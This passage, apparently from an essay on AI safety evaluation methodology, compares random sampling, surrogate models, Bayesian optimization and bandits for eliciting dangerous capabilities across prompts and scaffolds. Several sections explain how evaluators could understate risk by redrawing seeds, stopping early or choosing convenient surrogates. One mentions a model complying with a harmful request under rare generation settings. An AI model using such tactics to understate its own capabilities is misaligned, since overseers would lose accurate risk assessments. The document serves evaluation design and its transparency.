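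In the other dataset, oversampling did some harm. One important choice had a rare, influential option, while two other important choices had only common options. In the full multiverse, the choice with the rare option mattered less than one of the others. Round robin and sketching both ranked it too high, although their estimates of importance were already close to correct overall. They drew the rare option more often than its share of the list, which strengthened the evidence that this choice had an effect. An evaluator who used either method could similarly conclude that scaffolds matter more than prompts merely because the sample contained so many configurations with an unusual scaffold. The weights described above correct the average score but not this ranking.

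The 10% figure is not a reliable rule for elicitation. Liu and colleagues checked the first two criteria against the results of the full multiverse, which an evaluator who samples won't have. The evaluator would have to judge from confidence intervals whether the sample was large enough. The necessary share also depends on the number of options and how rare they are. Elicitation probably needs larger samples, because an agent's score varies between runs, while a regression on the same data always gives the same answer. Liu and colleagues were also trying to learn which choices matter across the whole multiverse, which they contrast with hyperparameter tuning, where engineers look for the settings that make a model perform best. An evaluator looking for a dangerous capability often needs to find those settings too.

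They also demonstrated how an analyst might use a partial sample. In a multiverse of 256 regressions about whether lenders approve more mortgages for women, they paused after 46, when the estimates had settled. From those 46, they could identify the same two influential control variables as in the full set, whether the applicant was Black and whether the applicant was married. They could also see that all the regressions fitted badly, because the models predicted a continuous number for a yes-or-no outcome. In a second example, they paused after 79 of 468 analyses and traced all the errors and warnings to a single type of regression.

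An evaluator could find a broken scaffold in the same way, before paying for hundreds of runs with it. However, if the evaluator then removed the scaffold from the list, the list would no longer be fixed in advance. It is safer to publish the first sample as a pilot, correct the list and draw a new sample from it.

### Averages and rare results

Other studies also suggest that random subsets are better for estimating averages than for finding rare results. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 396,360,216 regressions on the causes of welfare-state generosity. For each of 18 explanatory variables, they then drew 150 random subsets and averaged the share of statistically significant results. For every variable, that average closely matched the share in the full set. This strongly supports using sampling to estimate how often something happens, but it doesn't show that a small sample would contain the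 most extreme of the 3.57 billion estimates the regressions produced.

A random sample also reproduces any faults in the list. According to LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), the sociologist Katrin Auspurg reanalysed the study and argued that it had greatly overstated the uncertainty by including unjustified regressions. If she is right, a random sample of the same regressions would overstate it just as much.

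*The Instability of Safety* (2025) provides a small example from AI safety testing. It examines whether the language model Llama 3.1 8B refuses a prompt consistently under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. A single randomly chosen combination agreed with the majority of the 20 for 92.5% of prompts. The paper recommends at least three combinations per prompt for 95% agreement, and ten for more than 97%.

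These figures concern only the majority answer. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request under 19 of the 20 combinations and complies under one. Three random combinations will almost certainly give the right majority, but they have only a 15% chance of including the one where the model complies, and ten have only a 50% chance. That one case may be the most important to someone assessing misuse. The experiment also varied only the generation settings, which take no effort to change, so it is weak evidence about sampling across prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuned variants.

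An evaluator who samples configurations at random can reduce the risk of missing an important one by adding some by hand. Orben's thesis chapter *Improving Transparency* does this in a study of adolescents' well-being and their use of digital technology. One of the datasets allowed 603,979,752 reasonable analyses, mostly because the survey questions about well-being could be combined in so many ways. Orben ran 20,004 of them, using 1,667 measures of well-being. Of these measures, 60 were single questions or combinations from earlier research, and the other 1,607 were drawn at random.

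In elicitation, the hand-picked configurations could include the developer's recommended setup and the one that did best with the previous model. The evaluator should mark them and leave them out of the average, or at least weight them. Orben's hand-picked measures made up less than 4% of the total and could hardly affect the overall result, but ten hand-picked configurations added to a random sample of 60 would make up a seventh of the results.

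### Redrawing the sample

The main weakness of random sampling is that an evaluator who dislikes a draw can make another. About 4.3% of draws miss the whole top 5% of the list. Someone who wants a low score and tries 20 seeds has a

1 − 0.9569²⁰ ≈ 0.59

chance of finding at least one such draw. The evaluator can then run those 60 configurations, report all of them truthfully, and publish the seed that produced them.

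An evaluator can generate samples from 20 seeds in seconds, but needs some idea of which configurations are strong to choose between them. Without one, the evaluator would have to run all 20 samples, which costs up to $1.2 million, not much less than the full grid. But an evaluator can often make a good guess from an earlier model's results or a cheap pilot. An evaluator who only suspects that the 48 most expensive configurations are the strongest can look for a sample that contains none of them. One sample in eight contains none, so finding one takes eight attempts on average.

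Redrawing can raise scores too. A company that knows which configuration is strongest has a 4.2% chance of including it in any one draw, and a 57% chance of including it in at least one of 20 draws. The average is harder to manipulate. Even an evaluator who could predict every score perfectly, and chose the lowest of 20 sample means, would typically shift the result by only about 2.4 points. Redrawing is therefore a minor problem if the headline result is the average, but it can change the conclusion if the headline result is the highest score or the number of configurations above a threshold.

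Evaluators may also redraw a sample because they can't afford to run it. Under the uneven prices, each of the 48 most expensive configurations costs $50,000, so a draw that includes five of them costs $250,000 for those alone. Drawing again may lower the score, even if the evaluator doesn't intend it to, just as deleting the expensive configurations from a full grid may. Sampling the expensive configurations at a lower rate, with weights fixed in advance, avoids the problem.

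Stopping early creates a similar opening. Liu and colleagues designed their software so that analysts could watch the estimates and stop when they seemed good enough. That is reasonable for someone exploring their own data, but in a safety assessment it makes the number of configurations run depend on the results. Even when 72 of the 1,440 configurations are above the threshold, the first ten in a random order include none of them about 60% of the time. A developer who is free to stop then could report ten configurations, all below the threshold. The evaluator therefore has to fix the sample size, as well as the list, in advance.

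Random sampling with one draw and a fixed size meets the first three of the four conditions. The evaluator can fix the list in advance as easily as for a full grid, does not use results to choose what to run, and can easily report every run. Outsiders can check part of this by counting the 60 rows and repeating the draw from the published seed, but they cannot tell whether the evaluator tried other seeds first. Discarding an entire sample leaves no trace, unlike dropping a configuration from a full grid, which leaves a gap in the table. The fourth condition therefore fails unless the evaluator publicly commits to a seed before anyone can know which configurations it will select.

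## The case for estimating the unrun configurations with a fitted model

A random sample of 60 leaves 1,380 configurations without a score, but the 60 scores give some evidence about the rest, because all the configurations combine the same 27 options. If configurations with one scaffold have done well so far, untested ones with that scaffold will probably do well too. The evaluator can fit a statistical model, called a surrogate model, to the configurations already run and use the patterns it finds to estimate the other scores.

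### Adding up the options

The simplest surrogate is an additive model, which treats a score as a baseline plus a separate contribution from each option:

score = baseline + prompt + scaffold + settings + variant

The baseline is the score of one chosen configuration, and the options in that configuration contribute zero. The model has 24 unknowns, including the baseline, so 24 well-chosen configurations would be enough if the choices did not interact.

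Changing one choice at a time is an inefficient way to estimate these numbers, because most configurations provide information about only one option. In a fractional design, the evaluator runs part of the grid, chosen so that each option appears with a balanced mix of the others, and every run helps to estimate four contributions. With a budget of $60,000, changing one choice at a time gives each of the 24 configurations 1,250 runs, and the difference between two scaffolds is uncertain by about 4 points in either direction. Sixty balanced configurations give each scaffold 6,000 runs, which reduces the uncertainty to about 2 points. Perfect balance between every pair of choices would take 720 configurations on this list, but a set of 60 can come close.

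The extra configurations also let the evaluator check the model's assumption that the choices don't interact. An additive model with 24 unknowns fits 24 scores perfectly even if the choices do interact, but with 60 scores, interactions can show up as a poor fit. The evaluator can then add interaction terms, but estimating them requires running many more configurations.

| What the model includes | Numbers to estimate | Minimum cost |
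|---|---|---|
| Each option separately | 24 | $24,000 |
| Also every pair of options | 203 | $203,000 |
| Also every set of three | 780 | $780,000 |
| Also every set of four | 1,440 | $1.44 million |

The last row is the full grid. A surrogate therefore saves money only by assuming that most of the possible interactions are small.

### A case where two changes don't add up

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Ming Liu (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure word overlap with the correct answer. The table shows four combinations, all with tool use.

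| | Without self-reflection | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Without structured reasoning | 0.284 | 0.212 |
| With structured reasoning | 0.217 | 0.145 predicted, 0.271 measured |

Structured reasoning alone lowers the score by 0.067, and self-reflection alone lowers it by 0.072. An additive model fitted to the baseline and those two scores subtracts both amounts and predicts that the combination will be the worst of the four configurations, but it was the second best. Those results come from a single random seed. When Liu averages over ten seeds, the gap shrinks, but the predicted score of 0.175 is still below the measured 0.220.

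A fractional design can miss the same interaction. Tool use, structured reasoning and self-reflection can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations. A standard half-size design runs four of them, one with all three off and three with two on. In Liu's data, these score 0.047, 0.217, 0.212 and 0.054. An additive model fits all four scores exactly and predicts 0.211 for tool use alone, which actually scored 0.284, the highest of the eight. An evaluator relying on this design would have underestimated the model's best performance by about a quarter.

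An additive model with six parameters explains 91.6% of the variance in Liu's 32 scores. When Liu used the model to predict each configuration's score from the other 31, it explained 87% of the variance. Adding the ten possible pairwise interactions reduced this to 75%, because the larger model fit noise. Liu concludes that developers can assess each part independently.

The additive model is much less useful when an evaluator already knows that the agent needs tools and is choosing only among configurations that have them. Tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variance in the published scores, partly because configurations without it also lacked the command for submitting an answer. The model explains only about 40% of the remaining variance.

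A better argument for fitted models is that they average out random variation between seeds. Liu reports ten-seed averages for 11 of the configurations. An additive model fitted to the single-seed scores gives predictions that differ from these averages by a mean of 0.020, compared with 0.034 for the single-seed scores themselves. For these configurations, the model estimated typical performance better than a single run did, because each prediction drew on all 32 scores.

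The contributions may not carry over to another AI model. Adding self-reflection to tool use lowered the score by 0.072 with Llama 3.1 8B but raised it by the same amount with the 70B version, although this comparison also used only one seed.

### Prompts, questions and agents

An additive model of scores can predict impossible values, such as 105%. It also ignores which tasks a configuration solved. PromptEval, a method that Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed for testing many prompt templates, avoids both problems by predicting individual answers. It gives each template a strength θ and each question a difficulty β, and estimates the probability of a correct answer as

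P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

The probability is 50% if strength equals difficulty and 73% if strength is greater by 1. This kind of model comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had answered different questions.

The fitted model uses answers from all the templates and questions to estimate each template's score. A wrong answer counts against a template if most other templates produce the correct answer to that question, but if every template produces a wrong answer, the question is probably hard. A template that happened to get the hardest questions therefore doesn't receive an unfairly low estimate. Maia Polo and colleagues choose the combinations at random, while keeping the number of answers roughly equal across templates and across questions. A template's final score is its number of correct answers plus the sum of the predicted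 probabilities of a correct answer on the questions it never received, all divided by the total number of questions.

"Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs" reports accurate estimates for 100 prompt templates on MMLU using only as many evaluations as it takes to test two templates in full, though its conclusion gives a more cautious figure of two to four. At the lower figure, the evaluator runs about 2% of the questions with each template, and the fitted model predicts the results for the other 98%.

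The method estimated median performance across templates easily but usually needed more data for the extremes. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve. This is close to what an evaluator of dangerous capabilities wants to know, so the method is weaker where such an evaluator needs it most. Their proof that the estimates converge on the true values also requires the fitted model to be correct. Under the basic form of the model, a better template is better on every question. Gringras's map-reduce scaffold would violate this badly, since it lowered scores on multiple-choice tests and raised them on another test.

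Later work applies similar ideas to other missing results. *N²* (2025), a software package, reuses the PromptEval data on 15 AI models and 57 subjects. It estimates the spread of scores for a missing pair of model and subject from similar pairs. It still recovers the spread with 30% of the entries missing, though that is a much easier test than predicting 98%. *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering* (2025) predicts an AI model's full benchmark results from selected questions, which reduces the number of tasks rather than setups.

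*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to elicitation. It replaces the template's strength with the sum of two abilities, one for the AI model and one for the scaffold. The paper fits this surrogate to public results from coding benchmarks and uses it to predict the results of model-scaffold pairs left out of the fit, although each model and each scaffold appeared in the fitting data in other pairs. On SWE-bench Verified, the surrogate gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time. Predicting only from how often other agents solved each task gives 85%, and fitting the surrogate to all the results, including the ones it was supposed to predict, gives only 95%. This is the strongest evidence here that choices can combine almost additively in real agents.

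This evidence still concerns which tasks an agent will solve, and that depends heavily on task difficulty. Ge and colleagues also predicted the overall ability of 30 unseen pairs, about as accurately as testing each pair on ten randomly chosen tasks would have. Once a pair had been tested on about 40 tasks, starting from the prediction no longer made much difference. In the running example, ten runs cost $20. If the predictions were equally good there, estimates for all 1,380 untested configurations would be worth about $28,000 of testing, which is useful but far short of the $1.38 million full tests would cost.

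Their surrogate cannot predict the performance of a scaffold that was not in the data used to fit it, and they warn that abilities may no longer be additive as developers train AI models together with specialised scaffolds. There is already some sign of this in HAL's web-browsing results, where the better scaffold depended on the model's developer.

An additive model is most tempting for the 48 most expensive configurations, which combine the multi-agent scaffold with the long token budget, but it may underestimate them. An evaluator would test the scaffold with short budgets and the long budget with simple scaffolds, then predict the combination from those results. If several agents need a long budget before they achieve anything, the prediction would be too low for the configurations where the AI model is strongest. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026)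 objects to a more extreme version of this shortcut, inferring how an agent will behave from the bare model's answers, which it calls a "strong and unsubstantiated assumption".

### Predicting from similar configurations

A Gaussian process is a surrogate that can capture interactions without a separate term for each one. It assumes only that similar configurations tend to have similar scores. It gives a predicted mean and an uncertainty for every untested configuration, and the uncertainty is larger where the evaluator has run nothing similar. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery Through Bayesian Optimization*, compare it to a "state of belief" that changes as results come in.

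Suppose that, before any testing, the evaluator expects each configuration to score about 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.10. One configuration then scores 0.60, and the measurement error is negligible. For another configuration whose similarity to it is 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical, the predicted mean moves most of the way towards the new result:

0.40 + 0.8 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.56

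Its standard deviation falls to 0.10 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.06. If the similarity is only 0.2, the prediction moves to 0.44 and the standard deviation falls only to about 0.098, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing about that configuration.

With many tested configurations, the calculation combines all of them:

mean = m + kᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹(y − m)

variance = v − kᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹k

Here m and v are the score's mean and variance before testing, and y contains the measured scores. The vector k records how similar the new configuration is to each tested one, and the matrix K records how similar the tested ones are to each other, so that near-duplicates don't count twice. Σ is the measurement noise. A formula called the kernel assigns the similarities.

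Choosing a kernel is harder for elicitation than for most engineering problems. A temperature of 0.6 is closer to 0.7 than to 1.0, but scaffolds have no natural order or distance. One solution is to estimate from the data how closely the results for one such option follow those for another. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) did this for three image-recognition models and three datasets. With 12 prompts and 5 scaffolds, a sample of 60 configurations gives little evidence for such estimates.

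### Choosing runs that reduce uncertainty

A Gaussian process can also help decide what to run next. After a first spread-out sample, an acquisition rule picks the next configurations, the evaluator runs them and refits the Gaussian process, and the cycle repeats. Some rules are designed to find the highest score. Bell and colleagues instead used one that picks the configuration expected to reduce the total uncertainty over the space. This rule tends to favour a configuration that resembles many untested ones over one that is unusual or close to something already run.

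They compared the two kinds of rule on a support-vector machine, an older type of classifier, trained to tell benign from malignant tumour samples. Its accuracy depended on two numerical settings. Both rules started from the same sample and chose 23 further configurations. The optimising rule's results suggested a single region of good settings. The exploring rule's results showed that this region was part of a long plateau, where almost any value of one setting worked as long as the other changed with it. The best accuracy was similar under both rules.

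The optimising rule was sufficient for someone who only wants a good classifier. But an evaluator assessing misuse may need to know whether a model is dangerous in one unusual setup or in a family of ordinary ones, and only the exploring rule distinguished these in this example. This was a single illustration with two continuous settings, and scores may change much less smoothly between scaffolds.

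A larger study by Bell and colleagues shows how a Gaussian process can find an interaction. They trained image-recognition models with different learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples a model processes at each training step). Neither setting alone correlated strongly with accuracy (0.08 and −0.2), so an additive model would have suggested that neither mattered much. But the fitted surface showed that accuracy held up on two of the three datasets as long as both settings rose together. The formal test gave only weak evidence of an interaction, with the data about 1.7 times as likely under a model that allowed one as under a model that didn't.

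The exploring rule helps prevent cherry-picking because the formula for the variance contains the similarities and the noise but not the scores y. If the evaluator fixes the kernel and the noise level in advance, the rule picks the same configurations whatever the results are, so the evaluator could publish the whole sequence before the first run. In practice, modellers often re-estimate the kernel as results arrive, and then the results do affect what runs next. Bell and colleagues also suggest continuing until the test for an interaction is conclusive, which makes the number of runs depend on the results.

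### A test against 544 known results

In *A guided multiverse study of neuroimaging analyses*, Dafflon, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) tested a Gaussian process against a full grid. They used brain scans to predict the ages of people between 14 and 26. Two ways of cleaning the data, 17 thresholds and 16 measures of brain connections gave 544 analysis pipelines. After running 50 of these, they used the Gaussian process to predict the accuracy of all 544 and compared the predictions with the true results.

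The rank correlation was 0.397, where 1 means a perfect predicted order and 0 means one no better than chance. In a second task, which used 384 pipelines to distinguish autistic people from controls, it was 0.55. Both results came from a rule tuned to explore. In both tasks, a rule tuned to find the best pipeline quickly gave a worse estimate of the whole space.

A correlation of 0.397 is better than chance but too weak to pick out individual configurations. If true scores and predictions both follow bell curves, a surrogate this accurate would place about 14 of the running example's 72 strongest configurations in its own top 72, compared with between three and four by chance.

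Dafflon and colleagues also used the method to find the best pipeline for predicting age, repeating the search 20 times with 20 rounds of sampling each. The pipelines they list as optimal have average errors between 2.39 and 2.59 years, with a mean of about 2.45. Across all 544 pipelines, the errors ranged from 2.22 to 2.62 years, with a mean of 2.39, so at face value the "optimal" pipelines were slightly worse than average.

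The comparison is unfair because the two sets of numbers appear to come from different people. Dafflon and colleagues searched with 198 people and then measured the errors of the chosen pipelines on 50 others, while the full range seems to describe the 198. The 50 may have been harder to predict. The autism task has a similar pattern, with an average of about 0.65 both for the chosen pipelines and for all 384, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The published numbers therefore don't show whether the searches found unusually good pipelines. Scores for all the pipelines on the held-out people would show this.

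The method also required Dafflon and colleagues to run all 544 pipelines on a separate group of 50 people first, to work out which ones were similar. In elicitation, this would mean running every configuration on some of the tasks. Even 50 runs per configuration would cost $144,000, more than twice as much as the sample of 60. Dafflon and colleagues suggest building the map of similarities once from an existing dataset and reusing it. An evaluator could similarly use results from an earlier AI model, but the reversal that Liu found between two sizes of Llama suggests that such a map could mislead.

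### Predicted scores that look measured

A surrogate can satisfy the first two of the four conditions. The evaluator can fix the candidate list as easily as for a random sample, and can choose configurations without looking at scores by using a fractional design, a random sample or an exploring rule with a fixed kernel. Reporting every run is no harder than before, but the predictions can make the report misleading.

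A table with 60 measured scores and 1,380 predicted ones has the same 1,440 rows as a full grid, so readers can't tell from the row count that the evaluator never ran most of the configurations. The evaluator can mark the predicted rows and give the uncertainty of each prediction. Separating measurements from predictions is harder with a method like PromptEval, in which nearly every score combines a few measured answers with many predicted ones, so the evaluator should also state what share of each score comes from actual runs.

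Predicted scores can understate danger even when they are clearly marked as predictions. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and 72 configurations are above the level that requires safeguards, which is then about 16 points above the mean. Well-calibrated predictions vary less than the true scores, because a surrogate's predictions are close to the mean when it has little evidence. If their correlation with the true scores is 0.4, their standard deviation is only 4 points, and the highest of the 1,380 predictions will typically be about 13 points above the mean. The table would then show no predicted score above the level, and the three or so measured scores above it would look like rare exceptions. The evaluator can avoid this by adding up each configuration's probability of being above the level. If the surrogate's uncertainties are right, the total will be close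 to 72.

Fitting a model also gives the modeller new choices. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel is one. Dafflon and colleagues tried seven ways of mapping the similarities between pipelines before settling on one, and their paper names two kernels. Maia Polo and colleagues compared several versions of PromptEval, one of which did well on some benchmarks but poorly on another. It is reasonable for researchers to explore these options, but an evaluator who wants a low score could fit twenty surrogates to the same 60 results and publish the most convenient predictions. Fitting a surrogate can take only seconds, and there is no record of the discarded ones.

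Registering the surrogate along with the candidate list would prevent this, if the evaluator specifies the kernel, any interaction terms and the rules for handling failed runs. Publishing the individual runs would also help, because outsiders could fit their own surrogates without new runs. They could also predict each of the 60 configurations' scores from the other 59, as Liu did with 32, and compare the predictions with the measured scores. This comparison would be imprecise with only 60 configurations, since an observed correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.59.

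## The case for searching for the strongest configuration

Random samples and exploring rules spread runs widely because they are meant to describe the whole candidate list. An evaluator testing for a dangerous capability may only need to know how well the model does in the setup where it is most useful to a determined user, because that user would look for it. Runs on mediocre configurations then look like a waste. In a random sample of 60, on average 57 configurations are outside the top 5% of the list and use $57,000 of the $60,000 budget.

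*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of hacking ability should measure how far an attacker with a fixed computing budget could improve an agent. It lists seven earlier assessments, including OpenAI's of o3 and Anthropic's of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Several gave the agent more attempts or more steps, but none used its failures to rewrite the prompt or the scaffold. At least one developer accepts the principle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy under which the resources spent on elicitation, including prompt optimization, should reflect what the relevant threat actors have. The review scored the policy 75% on this point, partly because the policy doesn't specify how large those resources are.

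A search can still find a weaker configuration than an attacker would. Wei and colleagues note that real attackers might add a web browser, or study the agent's failures and rewrite the prompt by hand. The case for searching for the strongest configuration also doesn't apply to tests of typical use, because few people may run that configuration.

### Choosing the next configuration with a fitted model

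Bayesian optimization uses a surrogate model to search for the highest score. As in the exploring method of the previous section, the evaluator runs a configuration, refits the surrogate and uses an acquisition rule to choose the next one, but the rule is different. It favors configurations whose predicted score is high (exploitation) or whose prediction is so uncertain that the true score could be high (exploration).

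The upper-confidence-bound rule adds the two together:

value = predicted mean + κ × uncertainty

The evaluator sets the multiplier κ, and the rule picks the configuration with the highest value. Suppose three configurations remain. A closely resembles several that have done well, B resembles them only partly, and C is unlike anything tested so far. The numbers below are invented, and the highest value in each column is in bold.

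| | Predicted mean | Uncertainty | κ = 0 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.02 | **0.55** | **0.57** | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.56 | **0.62** | 0.68 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | **0.70** |

When κ is below 1.25, the search stays close to its earlier successes and runs A. It runs B when κ is between 1.25 and 2.5, and C when κ is higher. All three choices are defensible given the same data.

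Expected improvement is another common rule and has no multiplier to set. It asks by how much, on average, a configuration would beat the best score so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. If the best score so far is f, and a configuration has predicted mean μ and uncertainty σ, then

expected improvement = (μ − f) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f)/σ.

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. If f is 0.56, A has a 31% chance of beating it, B 16% and C 5%. But A would probably beat it by very little, so the rule picks B, which has an expected improvement of 0.005, compared with 0.004 for A and 0.002 for C.

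Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, adapted this rule to configurations that take different amounts of time by dividing the expected improvement by the expected duration. They note that the same idea works for money. If B uses the multi-agent scaffold and costs ten times as much as A, its expected improvement per dollar is about an eighth of A's, so the rule picks A. In elicitation, a search that divides by cost would therefore tend to avoid the 48 most expensive configurations, even though the model may be strongest there.

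Snoek and colleagues also compared Bayesian optimization with a full grid. They ran all 1,400 combinations of three settings for a program that finds patterns in protein-related DNA sequences. They then repeated each search 100 times on those 1,400 points, and Bayesian optimization reached low error rates with considerably fewer evaluations than going through the grid in random order. The grid was almost as large as the one in the running example, but its settings were numbers with a natural order, unlike scaffolds.

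*Where World Models Break* (2026) is a more recent comparison with random search. It tests methods of finding inputs on which a world model, a model that predicts how an environment will change, goes badly wrong. Each search could test 64 of 12,016 candidate inputs. Random search found one above a set failure score in 10.9% of attempts, compared with 40.6% for the upper-confidence-bound rule and 54.7% for the paper's own method. The average best score differed much less, at 1.512 for random search and 1.547 for the upper-confidence-bound rule. Random search's success rate implies that only about 20 of the 12,016 inputs were above the threshold, so this is close to the case in which a random sample of configurations does worst. However, the search was over inputs, so its success doesn't show that scores vary predictably enough between prompts or scaffolds for adaptive search to work there.

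### Bandit methods

A bandit method doesn't need a measure of similarity between configurations. It is named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and addresses the problem of dividing a fixed number of plays among many machines with unknown payouts. Here, each configuration is a machine, and each play is a few runs.

Thompson sampling is a simple bandit method. For each configuration, the evaluator counts successes and failures and turns the counts into a probability distribution for the true success rate. With no prior knowledge, S successes in N runs give the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S). The evaluator then draws one random number from each distribution, gives the next batch of runs to the configuration with the highest draw, and updates that configuration's counts.

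Suppose one configuration has succeeded in 12 of 20 runs and another in 8 of 20. The distributions for their success rates overlap, and a random draw from the second's distribution is the higher one about 10% of the time. The second configuration therefore still gets an occasional batch of runs, in case its first 20 were unlucky. If the counts reach 120 and 80 out of 200, the second configuration almost never gets another batch.

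Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, introduced Thompson sampling to prompt testing with a tool called FormatSpread. To measure how much accuracy depends on details such as colons, spacing and capital letters, the tool uses half its budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst. The tests used 320 formats and treated each task as having 1,000 questions, so a full grid would take 320,000 answers. Sclar and colleagues compared three ways of allocating 51,200 answers, 16% of the full grid, and measured how far the accuracy gap between the formats each method picked as best and worst fell short of the true gap.

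| Method | Error in the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | within 1 point |
| 160 questions for every format | within 4 points |
| Upper confidence bound | within 11 points |

Splitting the budget evenly beat one of the two adaptive methods, even though Sclar and colleagues had set that method's multiplier to the value that earlier research on prompts recommended. They tested models from 2023 or earlier on classification tasks, so the errors themselves may not carry over to agents.

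The same paper gives a reason to doubt that a Gaussian process would do well on this kind of choice. For each of 24 tasks, Sclar and colleagues tested 300 chains of three prompt formats, with one small change between neighbours. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along about 33% of the chains, which is the rate expected if the order were random. A Gaussian process predicts a prompt's score from the scores of similar prompts, so it has little basis for its predictions if similar prompts don't have similar scores.

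A bandit method avoids that problem, but it learns about each configuration only by running it. In the example, $60,000 pays for 30,000 runs. Thompson sampling with no prior knowledge would try almost every configuration once before concentrating on any. One batch of 20 runs for all 1,440 configurations takes 28,800 runs, so the budget would be nearly gone before the search could use what it had learned. A budget of 160 runs per configuration, as in FormatSpread, would cost about $461,000. Bandits therefore suit short lists, or evaluators who have good reasons to expect some configurations to do better. Their advantage over splitting the budget evenly can also be small. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) reported that, on a summarization task with Gemma-7B, bandits improved a combined measure of quality by at most about 4% over an even split.

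### Language models that write new configurations

Both kinds of search choose from a list written in advance. In other searches, a language model writes new prompts or scaffold code after seeing how earlier ones performed.

*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BudgetAPO, a prompt search method designed for small budgets. BudgetAPO first tests the starting prompt on 16 questions, then chooses a fixed set of 10 to 30 questions, using more if scores varied more from question to question. In each round, a second language model reads the current prompt, its score and up to three questions that prompt failed, and writes two new prompts. BudgetAPO tests both on the fixed set and replaces the current prompt if a new one scores higher. With 250 calls to the tested model, this allows 11 rounds if the set has 10 questions, but only 4 if it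 has 25. Those 250 calls are half the 500 runs that each configuration gets in the running example.

Scaffold searches work similarly. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), a "meta agent" reads the code and scores of earlier scaffolds and writes a new one. Each candidate costs more to test, since a scaffold may call the model many times per question. *RoboPhD* (2026), which develops agents by having them compete, gives a cost of up to $375 for 1,500 attempts at the ARC-AGI puzzles, even with a 25-cent limit on each.

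These searches can find options that nobody thought to list, which a full grid cannot do. But the candidate list grows in response to the results, so there is no full grid to compare them with. Snoek and colleagues could see how close their searches came to the best of 1,400 known results. When a language model keeps writing new prompts, nobody knows the best possible score, and "the top 5% of the list" has no meaning. Researchers can only compare one search with another using the same resources.

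Liu, Wang and colleagues compared six prompt optimizers on five models and seven benchmarks. They limited every search to 250 calls and started each one from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which averaged 59.0%. The five existing optimizers raised this average to between 59.8% and 61.5%. Their own optimizer, BudgetAPO, which they designed for this budget, raised it to 63.5%. They don't report a random search. The second-best optimizer changed from model to model, so an evaluator can't simply adopt whichever did best on the previous model.

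### Comparisons with random sampling at equal cost

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests whether searches like these beat a much simpler method, which has a language model write many programs without seeing any earlier program or score, then keeps the best. This method samples randomly from what the model tends to write rather than from a fixed list, so it still benefits from the model's knowledge. The paper compares it with ShinkaEvolve, a search system with dozens of settings, and, in machine-learning competitions, with a specialized system called AIDE.

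| Problem | Limit | Search system did better | Random sampling did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Heuristics for optimization problems | 50 programs | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

In the test closest to elicitation, Gideoni and colleagues had each method design scaffolds to help GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, answer questions from a mathematics competition. Random sampling evaluated 50 scaffolds and ShinkaEvolve about 60. When they retested the chosen scaffolds ten times, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating random sampling's in any one comparison, so there was no sign that the search had helped. Both did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The scores that guided the searches came from about 100 answers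 each, including repeats, and were so noisy that the searches mostly picked scaffolds that had scored well by luck.

A second simple method did better on two of the three problems in the table. It shows the language model randomly chosen earlier programs that ran without crashing, regardless of their scores, and asks it to write more. It matched or beat the search systems on 6 of 9 mathematical problems, 8 of 10 optimization problems and 6 of 10 competitions. Much of the benefit of search may therefore come from letting the language model build on earlier attempts, rather than from steering it towards high scores.

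As a compromise, an evaluator could have a language model write 50 scaffolds before testing any of them, publish them as the candidate list, and run them all. The scaffold test suggests that this would find a scaffold about as strong as ShinkaEvolve would, without the evaluator using earlier results to choose what to run next. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from one test with a small model on school mathematics. The competition results also show that feedback sometimes matters, and long hacking tasks may resemble machine-learning competitions more than single questions.

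Search sometimes finds better prompts than random methods do. In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), a search that kept the two best prompts at each step consistently beat random changes on the questions used for the search, but the gains did not always carry over to new questions. Both searches were tiny, one with two steps and the other with five.

### A search on hacking tasks

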